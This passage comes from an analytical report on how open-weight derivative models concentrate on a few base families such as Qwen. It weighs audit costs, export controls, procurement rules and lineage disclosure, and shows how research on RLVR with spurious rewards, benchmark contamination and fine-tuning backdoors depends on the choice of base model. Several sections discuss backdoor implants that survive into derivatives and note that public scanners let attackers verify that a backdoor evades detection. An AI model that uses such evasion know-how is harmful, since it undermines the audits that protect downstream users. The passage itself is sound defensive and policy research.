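Diversity also makes defense more expensive, because some of the best tools for inspecting a model work on only one set of weights. For example, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, is a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers can look for a feature that is active when the model is doing something specific, such as writing insecure code.

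Training Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, took about 15 percent as much computation as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. One set can serve many derivatives of the same base model. Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders trained on a base model usually also work on the publisher's chat-tuned version. Autoencoders trained on Gemma don't work on Qwen or Llama, so covering five model families means paying to train five sets.

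The loss model can be extended to a fixed budget. Suppose that without audits each base has a 1 percent chance of carrying an implant, and that all the defenders working on one base would find half of the implants. If they are equally likely to find a remaining implant in each hour of work, they would find 1 − 0.5^(1/5), or 13 percent, of the implants with a fifth of the effort.

| How defenders and derivatives are spread (q = 1, independent bases) | Chance that a base carries an undetected implant | Expected share affected | Expected squared harm |
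|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One base, all defenders | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.0050 |
| Five equal bases, a fifth of the defenders each | 0.87% | 0.87% | 0.0018 |

Five bases still protect much better against a large failure than one well-audited base, but the average share of derivatives affected is almost three quarters higher.

The penalty is smaller for tools that work on any model family. Microsoft intends its proposed backdoor scanner to work on most models with the usual design, so the main extra expense would be running it more often. Public tools for one dominant base model also help attackers, who can use them to check that a backdoor escapes detection.

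### Losing the supply of new models

A publisher can also stop releasing models, which would simultaneously affect everyone who relies on its next version. In July, Potkin (2026) reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* that Chinese officials had discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of the people she interviewed said the talks covered both open and closed models. Any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed letting developers release basic open-source tools after a simple filing, reviewing more advanced ones, and keeping the most sensitive models private or inside the country.

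The export rules China proposed on October 16 are milder. They would not apply to technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, or to the use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). New open-source exports could qualify for automatic licensing (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*). Until the final rules take effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies.

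The Chinese government has allowed releases to continue so far. An account affiliated with state television announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). But the exemption for public technology protects models that developers can already download. The next Qwen model would depend on the licensing process, which the government could tighten.

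A publisher may also stop for commercial reasons. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the long-term viability of the Chinese laboratories' business strategies as uncertain.

If the supply of new open models stopped, existing products would keep working but gradually fall behind, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Products built on closed models are more fragile because access can be cut off suddenly. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time.

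Judging by the Qwen scores, a company stuck with Qwen3.5 27B, from the generation that appeared in February, would have been about 42 points behind Qwen3.8 27B by late November. That is roughly twice the loss from spreading small models evenly over five publishers. If the company could move to K2 Horizon MoVA, the gap would shrink to 22 points.

This insurance works only if an alternative comes from another jurisdiction and somebody keeps it up to date. If all Chinese publishers stopped releasing models at once, developers working with mid-sized models would still have the current leader in that size range, but the best score available among the very largest models would fall from 47 to 31 on the Intelligence Index. Some American publishers would also lose a model whose output they use for training, as Thinking Machines has done with Kimi.

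### Who should pay for more bases?

Nathan Lambert, one of the two researchers who counted the derivatives, started the ATOM Project in 2025 to argue for more American open models. It calls for a laboratory with at least 10,000 advanced chips. At $2 per chip per hour, running that many around the clock would cost about $175 million a year. Shortly after the project launched, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that also publishes its training data.

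Public money can produce a competitive base. K2 Horizon comes from an institute at a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, and its publisher ranks third in the small-model class. The case against a subsidy is that companies already pay for several alternatives, and Nvidia leads the mid-sized class without a subsidy. A subsidized base also limits damage only if developers adopt it, and Beam 1.0 shows how easily an expensive model can go unadopted.

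Sequoia Capital, which has invested in Reflection, thinks that more pretraining will not be enough. It wants American laboratories to sell other companies the right to train on their best models' answers, perhaps as a condition of large federal contracts. This would make the alternatives stronger, but many of them might then be trained on answers from the same one or two models and share those models' weaknesses.

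#### Purchasing rules

Governments can influence demand through what they buy. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would bar federal agencies from using most AI from China and a few other countries. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* argues against a ban. A ban addresses distrust of one country's publishers, and it could either reduce or increase concentration, which is a separate problem.

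The February 2026 shares show both possibilities, again assuming a 10 percent share for Gemma. The effective number of bases would rise from 2.0 to 3.4 if every developer using a Chinese base moved to the remaining families in proportion to their shares, but would fall to 1.5 if they all moved to Llama. A cap on any one family's share, like the 50 percent ceiling proposed for operating systems in 2003, would limit concentration directly, but somebody would have to decide which buyers must give up their preferred base.

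A narrower rule would require diversity only where a shared failure would be most serious. Sequoia considers the risk of an undetectable backdoor acceptable for many consumer applications but not for defense, intelligence or critical infrastructure. If these made up 5 percent of uses and each lost 20 points of capability, the average loss across all uses would be 1 point. A regulator could let each electricity company keep a single base model, as long as neighboring companies don't all choose the same one.

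It is hard to decide what counts as high-stakes. An ordinary coding assistant may write software that later runs in a power station, and few people would have called a file-compression library critical infrastructure before the attack on xz Utils.

#### Disclosing lineage

These purchasing rules can work only if buyers know which base model a product uses. A lineage rule would require sellers to name the whole chain of parent models, much as some software buyers already require a list of components. Sellers could use CycloneDX, a widely used standard for such lists that has covered machine-learning models since 2023.

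Disclosing a model's base costs little compared with training one, and investigators can check many claims by comparing weights. A disclosure rule would not reveal distillation unless it also covered teacher models. Disclosure also creates a security risk, because it tells attackers which base to download and search for jailbreaks. Sellers could reduce that risk by giving the information only to customers and regulators.

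## What does a shared base do for research, and what does it distort?

A shared base makes research easier to compare, because when two papers start from the same model, readers can attribute a difference in their results to their methods. But the model's peculiarities can also affect every paper that uses it. In 2025 researchers found that some results about training models to reason held for Qwen models but mostly failed on others.

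### Why experiments need a fixed base

When two teams start from the same model and use the same data and settings, only their training methods and chance can explain a difference in their results. Suppose instead that one team trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with method X and another trains Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with method Y. Before this training, the Qwen model solves 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, and the Llama model solves 36.8 percent. If the teams finish at 70 and 58 percent, nobody can tell how much of the 12-point gap is due to the methods. Subtracting the starting scores doesn't isolate the methods' effect, because some models also learn more than others from the same training.

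*PaperSearchQA* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching scientific papers, tests competing methods on the same Qwen2.5 models "for a fair comparison". A popular base also saves work because researchers can reuse other teams' code, settings and published scores.

Testing on more bases is expensive. Researchers usually repeat each run with several seeds, the starting values for random choices during training. Three methods with five seeds each require 15 runs on one base and 60 on four. In *PaperSearchQA*, a training run took about 30 hours on eight A100 chips, or 240 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, 15 such runs cost $7,200 and 60 cost $28,800. That is a lot for many university groups, though little for a large company. The Georgetown research center CSET found that nearly 90 percent of the papers in its sample of research with open models had academic authors.

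The same 15 runs could instead cover five bases with one seed each. Suppose a method's true gain over a baseline varies between bases with a standard deviation of τ, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ. With b bases and n seeds on each, the variance of the estimated average gain is

τ²/b + 2σ²/(bn)

The 2 appears because both the method and the baseline have seed noise. The table uses invented values of 10 points for τ and 2 for σ.

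| Design for three methods | Runs | Standard error of the average gain across bases |
|---|---:|---:|
| One base, five seeds | 15 | 10.1 points |
| Five bases, one seed | 15 | 4.6 points |
| Four bases, five seeds | 60 | 5.0 points |

If the method's effect varies this much between bases, extra seeds on one base do little to improve the estimate of the average effect, but they help establish which method is better on that base, where the standard error is only 1.3 points. With a single seed, researchers also can't tell whether a base doesn't respond to the method or the run was unlucky. The formula treats the bases as independent, so five related bases would provide less information than five unrelated ones.

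*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), which uses a single Qwen2.5 model, states the same tradeoff. Using one base helps isolate the effects of training, but the conclusions may not hold for other model families or sizes.

### Random rewards that improved Qwen

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts each problem several times and a program rewards the attempts that reach the right final answer. One would expect this training to fail if the rewards were unrelated to correctness.

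*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct rewards with increasingly useless ones. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement in percentage points on MATH-500 and on the 2024 questions from AIME, a harder competition.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 | – |
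| Incorrect | An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Format | Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Llama 3 models and OLMo 2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse with the random and incorrect rewards. OLMo 2 improved substantially with correct rewards, so it could learn from this kind of training. Shao and colleagues also tried two methods that other groups had published for training with few or no correct answers. Both worked on Qwen2.5 models but, with few exceptions, failed on other families.

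Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers before the experiment. It had no way to run the code, but those answers were more often right than the others. Training with random rewards raised the share to as much as 95.6 percent. Making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" produced some of the same improvement without any training, raising the model's score from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same change lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

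The same sentence lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6 to 22.2 percent. Because two Qwen models of the same generation and size responded in opposite ways, a paper that reports testing on "Qwen" needs to name the exact model.

### Memorized questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen's training data had included the test questions (contamination). They gave each model the first 60 percent of every MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8 percent. The Qwen model also answered 53.6 percent of the incomplete problems correctly.

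Neither model reproduced any of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer test. On AIME, the Qwen model was given 60 percent of each question and completed 6 of the 30 from 2024 and none of the 30 from 2025. Qwen3 models showed similar signs of memorization on the older tests. These results are strong evidence that Qwen had memorized many of the older questions, but they don't prove that memorization caused the gains from random rewards.

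To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the training. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards, given only for wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance. But unlike the MATH-500 problems, the new ones are long calculations with decimal answers, and the researchers had to give partial credit for near misses. The model may have had fewer useful habits for random rewards to strengthen on such problems.

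The headline gains are also partly an artifact of low starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticized several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for understating how well the models scored before that training. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template substantially lowered the scores of Qwen's pretrained models, so some of the apparent learning was only adjustment to a format. A review on the research blog of the chip company Graphcore, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, roughly estimates that a fairer starting score would leave gains of about 15 points for correct rewards, 10 for incorrect ones, 5 for random ones and none for format rewards, which would put random rewards well short of correct ones.

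### Replies and newer experiments

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards work on strong models from any family. A Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved much less. This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but weaker evidence against contamination, because they report that both the original Llama model and R1 showed signs of contamination on MATH-500. One of the paper's authors works at an Alibaba research unit.

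Their explanation of why model strength matters is incomplete. If c of G attempts at a problem are correct, random rewards destroy an average of c(G − c)/G units of useful signal. With 16 attempts, that is 4 units if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. This loss equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have given, so on average random rewards leave nothing to learn from, however strong the model is. The formula may explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but not why those models improve.

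Another dispute concerns clipping, a limit on how far one training update can raise the probability of a token. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the cap would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the cap never restricts it. Shao and colleagues think this asymmetry lets random rewards strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, and the models they trained without clipping did not reliably improve. Chen and colleagues found that the limit applied to at most 0.2 percent of tokens and that models often improved without it.

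OLMo 2 later turned out to respond to random rewards under some conditions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined when this response begins, using snapshots the Allen Institute publishes from throughout the model's training. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards hardly helped on newly generated school mathematics problems. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones still had little effect. Random rewards began to produce large gains in some runs only during mid-training, when the institute trains the model on a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused text.

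Mao and colleagues found that about 0.1 percent more training data changed how a model responded to the same experiment. They compared a snapshot from the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, with one from 5 billion tokens later. They trained each snapshot 16 times, using identical sets of answers and identical random rewards for both. When they trained on answers written by the later snapshot, accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 points for the later snapshot and 2.9 for the earlier one.

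Results varied widely between runs, so a paper that used a single seed could have reported either a failure or a major success. The later snapshot gained an average of 4.5 points from training on the earlier one's answers, but in its best run it rose from 13.5 to 80 percent.

These gains on new problems show that a model can improve without having memorized the test questions. Mid-training may still have given OLMo 2 practice on problems like them, which could have a similar effect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the cause as unsettled but reports agreement that almost any reward can look useful on a test older than the model.

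### When a second base explains the result

A difference between two bases can also help researchers find out why a method works. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B after the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama about 30.

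Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its work and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama on examples of this behavior and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked equally well if they showed the same behavior. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens left Llama at roughly 30 to 35 percent, so longer answers alone did not explain the improvement.

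Gandhi and colleagues compared Qwen with Llama, which let them identify what Llama lacked and confirm the finding by supplying what was missing. They might otherwise have concluded from Qwen alone that reinforcement learning teaches a model to check its work, or from Llama alone that reinforcement learning hardly helps.

### Safety experiments

Research on attacks and defenses has the same problem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, point out that earlier studies used different assumptions, setups and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. They tested representative attacks and defenses under the same conditions and found that the effects depended heavily on the model and did not grow steadily with its size.

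Attacks that edit a model's weights directly had worked on earlier models but had less effect on modern open ones. Earlier research had found that in larger models, a backdoor taught in one language worked almost perfectly in others, but it didn't transfer at all in the models of 1 to 4 billion parameters that Li and colleagues tested. The same attack or defense could also work differently on the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of one model. Defenses designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks at another.

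This limits what we can learn from the existing backdoor experiments. The estimated range for the survival rate, q, relies on work by Boisvert, Zhan, Huang and their colleagues, who mainly used Qwen models. Qwen is a sensible place to start estimating the damage from an implant because it has the most derivatives, but we can't tell from these experiments whether a backdoor would survive better or worse in Gemma or Llama. Results from small models are also a poor guide to large ones. Even among Zhan and colleagues' three Qwen models, the backdoor survived best in the middle-sized one.

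In the loss model, spreading derivatives over equally risky bases left the average damage unchanged, but that result would also change if q differed between bases. Suppose each of two bases has a 1 percent chance of carrying an implant, but q is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. If all derivatives start on the first base and half move to the second, the expected share affected falls from 0.9 to 0.7 percent. If the two values of q were swapped, the same move would raise the share from 0.5 to 0.7 percent. Experiments on a single model family can't show which case is closer to the truth.

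The results of an attack that works only on Qwen overstate the danger to other models. This kind of error is worse when the result is about a defense, because developers who use another base may rely on protection they don't have.

### Which bases researchers use

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) examined 21 million scientific articles published up to June 2026 and separated papers that used a language model from those that only mentioned one. Of the 2026 papers that used a single model family, 44 percent used an open-weight one. Chinese families such as Qwen and DeepSeek accounted for the recent growth in open-weight use, while use of Llama and Mistral fell from 2025 to 2026. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model. They wrote roughly a quarter of the papers in the 2026 sample but accounted for 44 percent of the increase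 in open-weight use since 2023.

Some researchers build on models from other countries. Among more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, WIRED counted more than 100 from Chinese institutions in which Llama was a key element and more than 60 with American authors that used Qwen, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand*.

AI research as a whole is probably less concentrated on Qwen than new derivatives are. Keenable's *Llama remains research’s dominant open model* counted mentions in the titles and abstracts of 277,735 AI papers. In the third quarter of 2026, up to August 24, 1.92 percent mentioned Llama and 1.30 percent mentioned Qwen. This measure is weak because authors often name their base model only in the body of a paper, and a mention doesn't show that they used the model.

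Concentration can be much higher within a single field. Shao and colleagues called Qwen the default choice for open research on RLVR and cited ten papers that drew their conclusions mainly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The broader counts don't measure how many papers tested a method on only one model family.

Researchers sometimes have a scientific reason for choosing one base. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) studies reasoning strategies that work on familiar problems but fail on unfamiliar ones. Its authors tried Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B before choosing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama lacked the basic skills for the task, so its failures would have been hard to interpret, and a model that had already mastered the task would have changed too little during training. This is a reasonable way to show that a failure can happen, but it can't show how common the failure is, because the authors chose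 a model in which they could observe it.

Research may also help keep a popular base popular. If researchers develop methods on Qwen and those methods work best there, developers who want to use them have another reason to choose Qwen.

### Affordable checks

Researchers can keep most of the benefit of a shared base by running every experiment on a common reference model and a smaller version of each on one or two other model families. Testing three methods with five seeds on the reference base and two seeds on each of two others takes 27 runs, compared with 45 if all three bases get five seeds. At the cost of the *PaperSearchQA* runs, the 27 runs would cost about $13,000. Two seeds won't reliably detect a small difference, but they would often show that a large gain has disappeared.

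The additional bases should have different ancestors and, if possible, different teachers. For example, the R1-distilled Llama would be a poor check on an R1-distilled Qwen because they share a teacher. An additional base must also be able to learn the task. OLMo 2's failure to improve with random rewards was informative because the model did improve with correct ones.

Some useful checks don't require another base model. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with random or otherwise useless rewards as a control, which would add five runs to the original 15. If a new method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 25 points and random rewards raised it by 21, only about 4 points would be attributable to the new reward. Testing on questions written after the model's release requires no additional training. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, correct rewards had a clear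 advantage on AIME 2025, where the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

#### Bases with public training data

A fully open base, such as OLMo, comes with its training data as well as its weights. Wu and colleagues had to infer contamination from Qwen's ability to finish incomplete questions, but researchers using OLMo can search its training data for the questions. Snapshots of the model saved during training also let researchers trace when a behavior appeared, as Mao and colleagues did.

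Public data would also help safety research. Casper and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether removing dangerous scientific text before pretraining keeps a model from learning the subject. They note that precise comparison is difficult because publishers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computation the filtering took. In a backdoor experiment, researchers could add poisoned documents to OLMo's data at a known point and follow the effect through later training.

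Open data doesn't guarantee a clean base, because researchers find only what they think to search for, and outsiders can't easily confirm that a publisher trained on exactly the data it released. Fully open models can also be too weak for some experiments. OLMo 2 7B solved only 9 percent of MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, so it would have been a poor choice for studying advanced reasoning.

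If every researcher switched to OLMo, its peculiarities would replace Qwen's. For backdoor research, it would be better to use a Qwen model, because so many products descend from it; an OLMo model, because researchers can inspect its data; and a model from a third family.

If companies built their products on many different bases, researchers could still use common reference bases, so papers need not become harder to compare. But each safety result would apply to fewer products. Qwen models accounted for 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026, so a finding that held for every Qwen model would cover that share. If five families had equal shares, the finding would cover only 20 percent, and researchers would have to repeat the work on the other four families.
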